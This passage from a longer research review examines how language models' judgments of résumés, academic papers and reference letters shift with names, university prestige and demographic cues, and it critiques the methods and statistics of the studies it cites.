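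Some of those surnames may still have been in the training text, and the voters' first names would have helped the model. In another test, Dasanaike shuffled real first names and surnames within each racial group to make full names that belonged to nobody in the voter files. Gemini was at least as accurate on these as on real names, so it was not just recalling particular voters. Each first name and surname could still have been in its training text.

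A surname that was new to a model would still consist of familiar tokens. An invented surname ending in "-escu", for instance, would look Romanian. Researchers therefore can't assume that an invented name will give them a neutral comparison.

### Choosing names for a matched comparison

The names James and Jamal differ in frequency as well as in the race they suggest, and perhaps also in class connotations and number of tokens. Using more names does not by itself separate the effect of race from the effects of these other differences. If the Black names in a test are generally rarer than the White ones, averaging over a hundred of each will not remove the difference in frequency.

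When a study uses only a few names, one unusual name can skew the results. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models assess startup founders, uses 36 names, three for each gender in six groups. The paper acknowledges that this is a small number and that nobody checked whether the names convey the intended gender and origin. If one of three names belonged to a famous person and scored 0.6 points higher as a result, the average of the three would rise by 0.2 points.

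The choice of cue can reverse a conclusion about bias. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues compared cues for the same groups across 14.8 million prompts. The cues changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, and both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing many names, leaving out those shared with famous people, and varying class within each racial group. They can also match names on number of tokens and on frequency, preferably in the model's own training corpus. They need to recount the tokens for each model because a name like "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2.

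Researchers need to match names on frequency if they are testing whether perceived status explains why a model treats names differently. But if Black applicants' names are rarer in training text, matching removes part of the disadvantage that real applicants may face. A study of how a model treats real applicants, whether it scores or summarises their résumés, should therefore use names roughly as they occur in the population. An and Rudinger add that unequal treatment of names would still be unfair if tokenization caused it, although finding that cause might suggest a technical remedy.

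## What a model takes from a university, employer or publication record

A score that changes with an applicant's university or employer is harder to judge than one that changes with a surname, because a credential can be evidence of ability. A post at Harvard, for example, is some evidence of ability because a hiring committee examined the person's earlier work. It is also a sign of class, because wealthy families send more of their children to the universities that lead to such posts. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the model was influenced by the post's association with ability or with class.

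Credentials also differ in how closely they reflect what a person has done. A publication record lists the person's work, although money, free time and well-connected colleagues help produce it. A first degree mostly reflects how an admissions office judged the person as a teenager, perhaps decades ago. A credential's usefulness also depends on the decision being made. Where someone studied may help predict whether they will finish a doctorate, but it has much less to do with whether their business will repay a loan.

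### The case for using prestige

An evaluator who is unsure how good a piece of work is can reasonably consider where it came from. Suppose papers from university A have an average quality of 7 out of 10 and papers from university B an average of 6, with a standard deviation of 1 at each. A reviewer reads a paper and thinks it is an 8, but the reviewer sometimes misjudges papers. The best estimate of the paper's quality then lies between the reviewer's impression and the university's average:

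estimate = w × impression + (1 − w) × university average

w = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of the reviewer's errors)

The university affects the estimate less when the reviewer is more accurate. If the reviewer's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, w is 0.5, and the estimate is 7.5 for a paper from A and 7.0 for the same paper from B. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, w is about 0.94, and the estimates are 7.94 and 7.88.

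Economists call this statistical discrimination. Its accuracy depends on the group averages, which the evaluator may have wrong. The same reasoning would justify using an author's race or surname wherever group averages differ, so many people reject it even when the averages are accurate.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, reject this defence for their own experiment, in which a model reviewed identical papers under different affiliations. They argue that the affiliation added no information about the content, which was the same each time, so any difference in scores is bias. They also consider an editor who turns down a paper in the hope of a stronger one from a famous laboratory. That situation requires papers competing for a limited number of places, but their model judged each paper alone.

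Their main argument holds for the experiment, because the researchers assigned the affiliations themselves. But a reviewer who did not know this could follow the formula and still give the same paper two different scores. A test with identical papers proves that the affiliation changed the score, but whether the change was unreasonable depends on how much of the paper's quality the reviewer could judge from the text.

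### When the work makes the credential redundant

A credential is redundant if it no longer helps to predict quality once the evaluator has seen the work. One of the swaps in *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) replaces "A Harvard Medical School study found" with "A community college study found". A reader with only a sentence about the finding has more reason to care who ran the study than one with the full paper and its data.

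Even with the full paper, a model can judge some qualities more easily than others. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o score finance papers from 2024 conferences and then checked which appeared in the three leading finance journals within two years. Among 276 papers, those scoring one standard deviation higher overall were 44 per cent more likely to be published there, after allowing for their authors' school, publication record and editorial experience. The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. GPT-5's scores showed much the same pattern.

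A model can therefore learn something from the text about whether a paper is sound, but its rating of the paper's importance is a poor predictor of what editors will choose. An uncertain reviewer would have the most reason to rely on the author's reputation when judging importance.

The authors' credentials did not predict publication in this sample either. A conference committee had already selected the papers, which may have removed most of the difference between authors from famous and lesser-known schools. The evidence is limited because only 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals, and publication reflects editors' opinions as well as quality.

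Human reviewers weigh credentials heavily even when they can read the work itself. Lu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which 65 per cent of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance manuscript when the only author named was unknown, and 23 per cent when the only author named was a Nobel laureate.

### Identical papers from four universities

Howell and colleagues first released their study in 2025 and revised it in August 2026. They took ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and attached an invented author to each. The author worked at Harvard, Stanford, or a less selective public university in one of the same two states, either Bridgewater State in Massachusetts or California State University, Stanislaus. Matching the universities by state kept geography from explaining the results.

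The model, GPT-4o-mini, identified who had actually written six of the ten papers, probably from preprints and press coverage, so the researchers reworded titles and abstracts until it no longer did. They combined 40 names, four universities and ten papers, and ran each combination 50 times with each of five prompts. This produced 402,500 responses, including 2,500 to anonymous versions of the papers for comparison.

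| GPT-4o-mini's judgement | Harvard or Stanford | Bridgewater State or Stanislaus |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's quality score, from 1 to 100 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Reviewer's quality score, from 1 to 100 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Editor rejects without review | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 6.4% | 6.9% |

The difference in the editor's scores was small, but it remained significant in the physical, biological and social sciences after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when many tests are run. The penalty was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7 per cent. The difference in the reviewer's scores remained significant after the correction only in the physical sciences.

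The evidence on rejections is much weaker. The half-point difference in the reviewer's recommendations was barely significant (p = 0.045), and almost all of it came from the three biology papers. The editor rejected only biology papers, and its rejection rate stayed at almost exactly 10 per cent whatever the affiliation, as it would if the model rejected the same one of the ten papers nearly every time. In that case, affiliation had little chance to change the decision.

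One result on rejections remained statistically significant after correction. In the reviewer's recommendations, women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 1.6 percentage points.

Howell and colleagues also report that revealing an author's identity lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points. The rate was 8.2 per cent for anonymous papers and 6.7 per cent for the rest. There were only 500 anonymous responses to that prompt, and in a simple comparison the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

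Repeating each combination 50 times makes the averages for these ten papers precise but provides little evidence about other papers. A leading journal had already accepted all ten, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers, which is plausible but untested here. The results also come from an old model version, which OpenAI released in July 2024 and the researchers ran between December 2024 and February 2025.

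### Invented careers

Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, generate 8,000 fictional CVs to test what it associates with academics at different universities. The academics at Harvard and Stanford had an average of 39 publications, compared with 15 at the other two universities. They were also much more likely to have tenure, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. Across the CVs, 55 per cent of the men and 31 per cent of the women had tenure, while the national figures are 54 and 41 per cent.

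Expecting more publications from a Harvard professor is reasonable, but the expectation about tenure is wrong. If a model used that tenure expectation to fill gaps in a real application, the averages in the formula would be wrong too.

The prompt for the CVs stated the university's prestige level and the person's gender and race, and asked for a realistic career. The CVs therefore show what the model does with those labels, and it might infer less from the word "Harvard" alone. A different model produced the reviews. The CVs had large gender gaps, while average gender differences in the reviews were tiny, so strong expectations about a group need not produce equally strong differences in evaluation.

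### Stated ratings and the probabilities behind them

A model that states the same rating for two authors may still have leaned slightly towards one of them. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, looked for such leanings with 252 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They attached eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones to each paper and compared every pairing. The stated rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model writes. For seven of their nine models, they also calculated a token-level rating:

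token-level rating = sum over ratings of (rating × its probability)

Suppose a model assigns a 60 per cent probability to a rating of 6 and 40 per cent to a rating of 7 when one university is named, and 55 and 45 per cent when another is named. The stated rating is 6 both times, but the token-level ratings, which are weighted by probability, are 6.40 and 6.45.

The table covers the papers that the conference accepted. The percentages of untied pairs are calculated from the published results.

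| Model | Ties, stated | Higher-ranked university wins, of untied pairs, stated | Ties, token-level | Higher-ranked university wins, of untied pairs, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 94% | 74% | 5% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 56% | 13% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 61% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral Small | 81% | 72% | 5% | 69% |
| QwQ 32B | 68% | 70% | 21% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 77% | 59% | 3% | 54% |
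| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 78% | 58% | 3% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 67% | 77% | – | – |
| GPT-4o Mini | 79% | 71% | – | – |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities. In Ministral, these universities won 4 per cent of all pairs on stated ratings but 69 per cent on token-level ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that post-training may hide a preference without removing it.

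The table supports a simpler explanation, that whole-number ratings miss small differences that token-level ratings pick up. Among untied pairs, the preference was slightly weaker at the token level in five of the seven models and stronger only in the two Llama 3.1 models. A lead of 0.01 also counts as much as a lead of 2, so counting wins doesn't measure how large the differences are.

Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. With Gemini, 17 per cent of accepted papers fell below a simulated acceptance threshold when they carried the name of a lower-ranked university, compared with 10 per cent when they carried the name of a higher-ranked one.

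Prestige may not be the only cause, because the comparison mixes it with nationality and national wealth. The higher-ranked universities were in the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and China, while half of the lower-ranked ones were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Vietnam. The authors also had names typical of their university's country.

Every model also rated a paper higher in at least a fifth of comparisons when its author had 100 papers at leading venues rather than none, and rarely rated it lower. GPT-4o Mini rated the paper higher with the longer record in more than 40 per cent of comparisons on accepted papers, but with a higher-ranked university in only 15 per cent of all pairs. This is consistent with models giving more weight to credentials that reflect a person's work more directly, though 100 papers against none is an extreme contrast.

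### Prestige, country and journal

*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* tries to separate prestige from country. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 scenarios about scholarships, jobs, loans, health research grants and public policy proposals. The average scores out of 10 were:

| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
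| High prestige | MIT: 7.76 | National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM): 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.47 | Universidad de Guayaquil: 7.45 |

Averaged over the two regions, high prestige added 0.19 points (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.28). Averaged over the two levels of prestige, being in the United States added 0.13 points (0.04 to 0.22). The study concludes that prestige matters more than country, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two effects equals the gap between UNAM and Framingham State, which was only 0.06 points (−0.07 to 0.19).

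MIT also accounts for most of both effects. It scored 0.23 points more than UNAM, while the other three universities were within 0.08 points of one another, so the models may simply have favoured one world-famous university. The differences are small, at about 2 per cent of the scale, and would matter mainly when candidates are nearly equal.

University prestige added 0.28 points (0.08 to 0.48) even in decisions about business loans. Academic ability is a weak reason to favor a loan applicant, so the models may be treating the university as a sign of wealth or class. But the intervals for the five kinds of decision overlap, so the study doesn't show that prestige mattered more for loans than for scholarships.

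Another experiment varied whether the candidate had published in *Nature* or in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known journal that the study's first author edits.

| | *Nature* | Little-known journal |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| Universidad de Guayaquil | 7.82 | 5.69 |

The journal made a difference of 1.94 points (1.81 to 2.06) and the university 0.34 points (0.18 to 0.50). The university comparison mixes prestige with country, because it leaves out the other two universities. The journal effect is easier to defend than the university effect, at least for research posts. *Nature* rejects most submissions, so publishing there is evidence about the work itself for an evaluator who does not have the article.

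The gap between the universities was 0.53 points with the little-known journal but only 0.15 with *Nature*. This fits the formula, in which the university matters less when the evidence of quality is strong. It could also be a ceiling effect, since the models seldom gave scores much above 8.

### Choosing whom to help

Models do not favour high status in every decision. In AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), *Need or Reputation?*, a model plays a professor who can share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one person. The researchers varied the requesters' academic rank and country, covering 112 countries, but not their university.

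Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o chose the person from the Global South over the person from the Global North 87, 80 and 75 per cent of the time. Their choices seemed to depend mostly on national income. When the two countries were equally rich, the estimated figures fell to 60, 48 and 35 per cent. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, favoured the person from the Global North and chose the person from the Global South 30 and 15 per cent of the time.

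The larger models did not generally favour senior academics either. GPT-4o almost always chose a PhD candidate over a postdoctoral researcher, a tenured professor or an undergraduate. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles and datasets, but preferred the tenured professor 73 per cent of the time when asked for a CV.

A model could favour a poorer student when sharing an article and a Harvard professor when judging one without contradicting itself, because sharing depends partly on need. The study is still evidence against the idea that models apply one ranking of people from their training text to every task. The choice was artificial, though, as every model agreed to help when only one person asked.

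### Has post-training corrected only demographic cues?

Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training has reduced bias linked to race and gender but has not targeted institutional prestige. They cite their own results and a hiring audit in which models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion because its results for names were not statistically significant.

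Arabic names scored 0.09 points higher than Anglo names, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.20. The difference was not significant, but the result doesn't rule out an effect. The interval overlaps the one for prestige, so the two effects could be similar in size, though the name difference favours the minority group. Howell and colleagues also found small penalties for women in the editor's scores that remained significant after correction.

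The evidence on hiring is also mixed. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on résumés that varied in name and college. It concludes that newer models have largely overcome gender and racial bias but not educational bias. In Llama, the share of occupations with educational bias rose from 20 to 40 per cent between versions 3 and 3.1. Most of the models improved over time, however. In GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the estimated differences between Ivy League colleges and women's or historically Black colleges averaged no more than 0.01 points on a 10-point scale. Women's and historically Black colleges also signal gender and race, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of prestige from that of demographics.

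Not all models favor famous authors. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) found that attaching a prominent male economist's name to a paper raised its rating by about 0.4 points in GPT and Gemma and 0.2 in LLaMA, but made no clear difference in Claude.

None of these studies measured the effect of both kinds of cue before and after post-training, so they can't show that post-training corrected the effect of one and not the other. The pattern could also arise because models never gave names much weight when judging research, or because they treat a university as relevant evidence and a surname as irrelevant. AlDahoul and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their comparison of large and small models, which differ in size and training text as well as in post-training.

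The studies also tend to attribute prestige effects to the training text without examining any of it. This is plausible, because word vectors trained on web pages can recover a rough ranking of occupations. But post-training could also have introduced or strengthened these effects, for example if the people rating the model's answers favored ones that deferred to famous institutions.

A researcher could test this by comparing an open model such as OLMo 2 before and after post-training. They could give both versions the same review, changing only the university and cutting the text off just before the rating, then compare the probabilities of each possible rating. A prestige gap present before post-training must have come from pretraining, and editing the text about those universities could then help identify its source.

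## How an inferred status enters a written evaluation

A model writing a recommendation predicts each word in turn, so a name or credential can influence the wording at many points, even if the facts stay the same. "Capable" and "exceptional" give a reader different impressions of the same work history, and whichever word the model picks also affects what it writes next.

### From a name to a sentence

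Suppose a model has read an application and written "I found the candidate". Its next word depends on the vector at "candidate", which reflects the applicant's name, university and work history. If the model links the name with high status, this vector may differ slightly from the one another name would have produced.

The final layer turns the vector into a number for each token, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities. The odds between two tokens equal e raised to the difference between their logits. In the invented example below, the next word can only be "exceptional" or "capable". With name B, "exceptional" has a probability of 20 per cent. Name A raises the logit of "exceptional" by 0.54 relative to that of "capable", which multiplies the odds by about 1.7 and brings the probability to 30 per cent. After the chosen word, the model recommends for or against an interview.

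| Invented probabilities | Name A | Name B |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptional" comes next | 30% | 20% |
| "Capable" comes next | 70% | 80% |
| Interview recommended after "exceptional" | 90% | 90% |
| Interview recommended after "capable" | 50% | 50% |
| Interview recommended overall | 62% | 58% |

The figure for name A is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.62. The chance of a recommendation differs by 4 percentage points even though the name affects only the adjective in this example. In a real model, the name stays in the text and can also affect every later word directly. It can even influence someone who reads the finished evaluation without seeing the name.

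A given change in a logit has the most effect when two words are almost equally likely. If "exceptional" started at 1 per cent with name B, name A would raise it only to 1.7 per cent. Many systems always pick the most probable word. With the probabilities in the table, such a system would write "capable" for both names, and the two evaluations might be identical. If "exceptional" started at 45 per cent with name B, name A would raise it to 58 per cent, and the evaluations would differ from that word onwards.

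### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tried to measure the internal state itself. They wrote some sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and some typical of a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They ran both sets through a model and recorded the activations at a middle layer, averaged over the tokens in each sentence. The expertise direction is the difference between the averages for the two sets:

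e = (mean activation for expert sentences) − (mean activation for novice sentences)

A person's expertise score is the projection onto this direction of the activation at the last token of the text about that person.

The models tested were the post-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, all small by current standards. As a check, users asked work-related questions and stated their occupation. In nearly every field, the score was higher when the user worked in that field than when they had an unrelated job.

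They then tested whether the direction affects decisions by steering the models, which means adding a multiple of e to the activations while the model runs. Each model read 111 résumés for an IT job, in versions with different names, and answered whether to hire the candidate. The hiring rates were:

| Model | Steered towards expert | No steering | Steered towards novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
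| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Changing this part of the internal state can change a decision, but the changes made to the state were large. In a related question-answering experiment, Fuentes and Mueller moved the activations by five to ten times the average distance between the expert and novice sentences, probably much further than a name would move them.

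Natural differences between candidates were far smaller. In Gemma-2-2B, the average expertise score was 35.07 for candidates the model hired and 34.84 for those it rejected. In Llama, rejected candidates scored slightly higher than hired candidates, so that model's decisions must normally depend mostly on something else. The direction may also not be specific to expertise, since directions the researchers built for qualities such as leadership and motivation pointed much the same way, and steering Llama towards "collaboration" raised its hiring rate to 100 per cent.

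### What demographic cues changed

Most of the evidence that demographic cues change the expertise score comes from the question-answering task. Users asked questions typical of 20 occupations and added a remark such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income". Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The high scores for low-income users are the opposite of what a simple link between wealth and competence would produce.

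Stating a relevant occupation usually raised the score and narrowed the gaps between groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama, as expected if the models rely on demographic cues only when they have little other information. In Gemma-2-9B, however, it often widened the gaps.

Fuentes and Mueller also measured the reading level of the answers, using two standard formulas based on features such as sentence length and unfamiliar words. Race and gender made little difference, but in most occupations users who said they had a high income received more complex answers. This is the study's clearest sign that a status cue affected what the models wrote. However, users stated their income, so the models did not have to infer it, and the texts were answers to users, not evaluations of them. A simpler answer might also be more helpful, although there is little reason to think that a developer needs one because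 of a low income.

The income gap appeared only after post-training. Gaps between adults and children and between graduates and non-graduates also grew, so post-training may have taught the models to adapt their answers to the user, and so exposed an association they already had. It may instead have created the association. The expertise direction does not fully explain the income gap, since Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users high expertise scores.

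The hiring results are weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Its main text describes demographic differences in the internal signals that influence hiring, but the detailed results show no significant differences by race or gender in expertise scores or hiring rates. In Gemma-2-2B, the average expertise scores for Black and White men and women were all between 34.91 and 35.07. The study shows that a model can have an internal state that affects hiring, and that demographic remarks can change that state in another task, but it does not show that a name changes a hiring decision by changing that state.

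### Letters and résumés written by models

Earlier researchers looked only at the finished text. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), Wan, Pu and colleagues had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model, write reference letters from Wikipedia biographies, changing the name and gender in each but keeping the career the same. Letters for men had more "agentic" sentences, which present a person as leading, deciding or standing out, while letters for women had more "communal" ones, about kindness and getting on with others. From the same biography, ChatGPT praised a woman's "kindness and willingness to help others" and a man's "experience in the food industry".

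The difference in agentic language was highly significant in both models. In ChatGPT, it comes to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, assuming about half of the 6,028 letters were for men. Men's letters were also more positive and more formal, although in each model one of these two differences was only marginally significant.

Wan and colleagues also examined sentences that the biographies did not support, which they call hallucinations. In both models, these sentences were even less agentic for women than the letters as a whole. But the method counts any unsupported sentence, including ordinary praise that a biography would rarely confirm, such as calling someone a joy to work with. The result is therefore better evidence of bias in the models' praise than in the facts they invented.

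Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, asked GPT-3.5 to write ten résumés for each of 32 names. They told the model little besides the name and that the person was applying for a job in the United States. Women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than men's. Fifteen résumés with Asian names and three with Hispanic names included work or education abroad, but none with White or Black names did, even though the researchers had chosen names unlikely to suggest an immigrant.

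When the same model scored complete résumés, the differences were much smaller. On one of three prompts, résumés with white names scored an average of 0.8 to 1.1 points out of 100 higher than those with other names. Race made no significant difference on the other two. As with the invented academic CVs, the model's expectations varied more between groups than its evaluations did.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 13 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that significantly favoured men in yes-or-no hiring decisions.

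### Whether newer models still do this

Keita and colleagues had five models write short recommendations for 2,484 résumés. As in the earlier letters, the models described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency than men. However, the applications themselves described women and men differently, so that a woman's might call her "empathetic" and a man's might call him "decisive".

To separate the effects, the researchers paired the descriptions in each of 300 résumés with both a woman's and a man's name, title and pronouns. Differences in warmth and agency mostly followed the descriptions, and changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect. The models were largely repeating or developing words already in the application, so the experiment offers little evidence that a name alone still makes a recommendation warmer or less agentic.

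The same cues had a clearer effect on estimated salaries, so a model can seem even-handed in its recommendations but still favour men in its salary estimates. All five models estimated average salaries 1 to 3 per cent higher for the men's versions. With identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it described a senior expert with fairness training.

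A name can also affect a text's wording in ways that measures of warmth and agency would miss. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined 30 real German job-matching profiles with 40 German and Turkish names. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 write a résumé for each combination, then deleted the names and contact details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still reliably tell whether the original name was male or female from subtle differences in the use of neutral words with similar meanings. It was much less successful at telling German from Turkish names.

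Removing a name after a model has written the text may therefore be too late. But a classifier can rely on consistent but harmless differences, such as a preference for one of two equally flattering synonyms, so its ability to tell the résumés apart doesn't show that an employer or another model would treat them differently.

### Nearly a million résumé summaries

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) separated facts from evaluation more directly. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from standard American descriptions of job tasks and matched them with real job advertisements. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B then wrote 982,656 summaries. The names covered men and women in four racial or ethnic groups.

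Each summary had four sentences. The first three had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to avoid gendered pronouns, and 99.6 per cent of summaries left out the applicant's first name. Readers of those summaries could learn about the name only through the wording.

On average, the name made almost no difference. The largest gaps between groups were 0.7 tokens in length and 0.01 in sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences remained mostly accurate. Word choice varied a little more, especially later in the summary. In Llama, changing the name reduced vocabulary overlap by 2.5 percentage points in the first sentence and 5.7 in the third, beyond the usual difference between repeat runs. This increase is to be expected, because each word affects the ones after it.

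The researchers measured agency in the fourth sentence with the classifier from the earlier study of reference letters, which scores each sentence from 0 to 1. They ran every prompt twice. The models always picked the most probable token, but small computational differences sometimes changed the text. For each model, the researchers set a threshold that the difference in score between repeat runs exceeded only 5 per cent of the time. They then counted how often changing the name produced a difference above that threshold. The table shows the pair of groups with the highest rate in each model.

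| Model | Large differences between repeat runs | Large differences between names, highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 5.3% |

Averages hide these cases because they are rare and go in both directions. The classifier's scores may also exaggerate them. Llama's output for one applicant for chief executive included "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name, and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when the applicant had a Black man's name. The agency scores were 0.08 and 0.90, but a human recruiter might barely notice the difference in wording.

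Changing a name to one from another racial group produced large differences more often than changing it to one from the same group. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the demographic contrast between the names matters. But they used only one surname for each racial group, so changing the race altered both the first name and the surname, while changing the gender within a race altered only the first name. The models may have been reacting partly to the larger change in the text.

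### Directional bias and symmetric instability

Directional bias consistently favours one group over another. Symmetric instability means that a person's result depends on the name but neither group gains overall. The difference is easiest to see with invented scores for four applicants, each assessed under two names:

| Applicant | Directional bias: name A | Directional bias: name B | Symmetric instability: name A | Symmetric instability: name B |
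|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7. Under directional bias, two applicants get an interview when given name A, and one does when given name B. Under symmetric instability, two get an interview with name A and a different two with name B, so the name decides the outcome for all four. An audit that compares group averages or interview rates would miss this instability. To detect it, an audit must compare each applicant's results under the two names before averaging.

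Symmetric instability, where changing the name raises evaluations about as often as it lowers them, is unfair to the individual, since a name should not decide who gets an interview. But it is weak evidence of status bias. If a model favored people whose names suggested high status, the same names should usually get the better evaluation. A status association could still produce a mixed pattern if it helped applicants for some jobs and hurt them for others. For example, a name that suited a chief executive's application might seem out of place on a cleaner's. Testing this would require comparing names by status within each occupation.

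### Whether the wording changes a hiring score

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the differences in wording matter by having GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They gave the models either the original résumé, Gemma's evaluative sentence alone, or Gemma's whole summary. Each of 5,000 cases had eight versions that differed only in the original name.

The researchers also counted how often two versions fell on opposite sides of a cut-off score of 6. If six of the eight versions reach the cut-off, 6 × 2 = 12 of the 28 possible pairs disagree, or 43 per cent. The average results were:

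| Model giving the score | Text it read | Gap between highest and lowest score | Cases with a gap of 2 or more | Pairs that disagree at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
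| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the models read the résumés, their scores favored some groups over others, but the bias was very small. GPT-4o-mini gave the highest average scores to Black and Hispanic women and the lowest to White and Asian men. When it read only the evaluative sentence, its fit scores no longer differed significantly between groups, but the scores for the same applicant varied more. Versions of the sentence that differed more in agency also tended to differ more in score, which suggests that the wording accounted for some of the effect.

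Scores based on the whole summary varied about as much as scores based on the résumé, so the factual sentences seem to have reduced the variation in most cases. They did so less well where the evaluative sentences differed most. Among the tenth of cases with the largest differences in agency, GPT-4o-mini's scores varied by at least 2 points in 15 per cent of cases when it was given the whole summary, compared with 7 per cent when it was given the résumé. An employer who receives only an evaluative sentence therefore faces a greater risk than one who also receives the facts.

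Much of the instability has little to do with names. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large difference in wording, the wording also varied unusually when the model ran twice with the same name. In these cases, the model was probably almost equally likely to describe the applicant in either of two ways, so almost any small change could have switched the description. An employer could find most of these cases by generating each summary twice and comparing the results, without knowing the applicant's race, gender or class. A person could then review the summaries that disagree.

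## Whether stronger associations produce more biased decisions

If a model favours applicants because it links their surnames with high status, models with a stronger link should favour them more. Researchers have tested this by measuring associations and decisions in the same models. Their results conflict, in large part because they gave the models different tasks.

### Forced answers, volunteered inferences and decisions

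A researcher can give a model a surname and tell it to divide 100 points of probability among universities of high, middling and low prestige. Because the model has to answer, this measures a forced association. If the model is also allowed to say that a surname is not enough information, any status it still assigns is a volunteered inference. Neither measure shows whether the surname affects the model's decision on an application. That requires a matched comparison, in which the model scores applications that are identical except for the surname, and any difference in scores is a change in the decision.

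A model could do one of these without the others. Someone who has to guess a stranger's school from a surname may guess well but still consider the guess irrelevant to a job application.

### Associations in embeddings and errors in applications

Researchers first encountered this problem with word embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) predicts bias in software that uses the embeddings. They trained embeddings with skip-gram and with fastText, a related method that also uses fragments of each word's spelling. They then weakened or strengthened the associations, either by removing sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished embeddings, and trained new software on each version. One program identified which person a pronoun refers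 to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They measured bias as the difference in precision or recall between groups, for example between hate speech aimed at men and hate speech aimed at women.

In the pronoun task, stronger associations accompanied more bias when the vectors came from skip-gram, but not when they came from fastText. In English hate speech detection, association strength and bias had no overall relationship. Both sets of vectors came from tweets, but before any adjustment, the program using fastText vectors had 10 points more precision for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while the one using skip-gram vectors had 4 points less.

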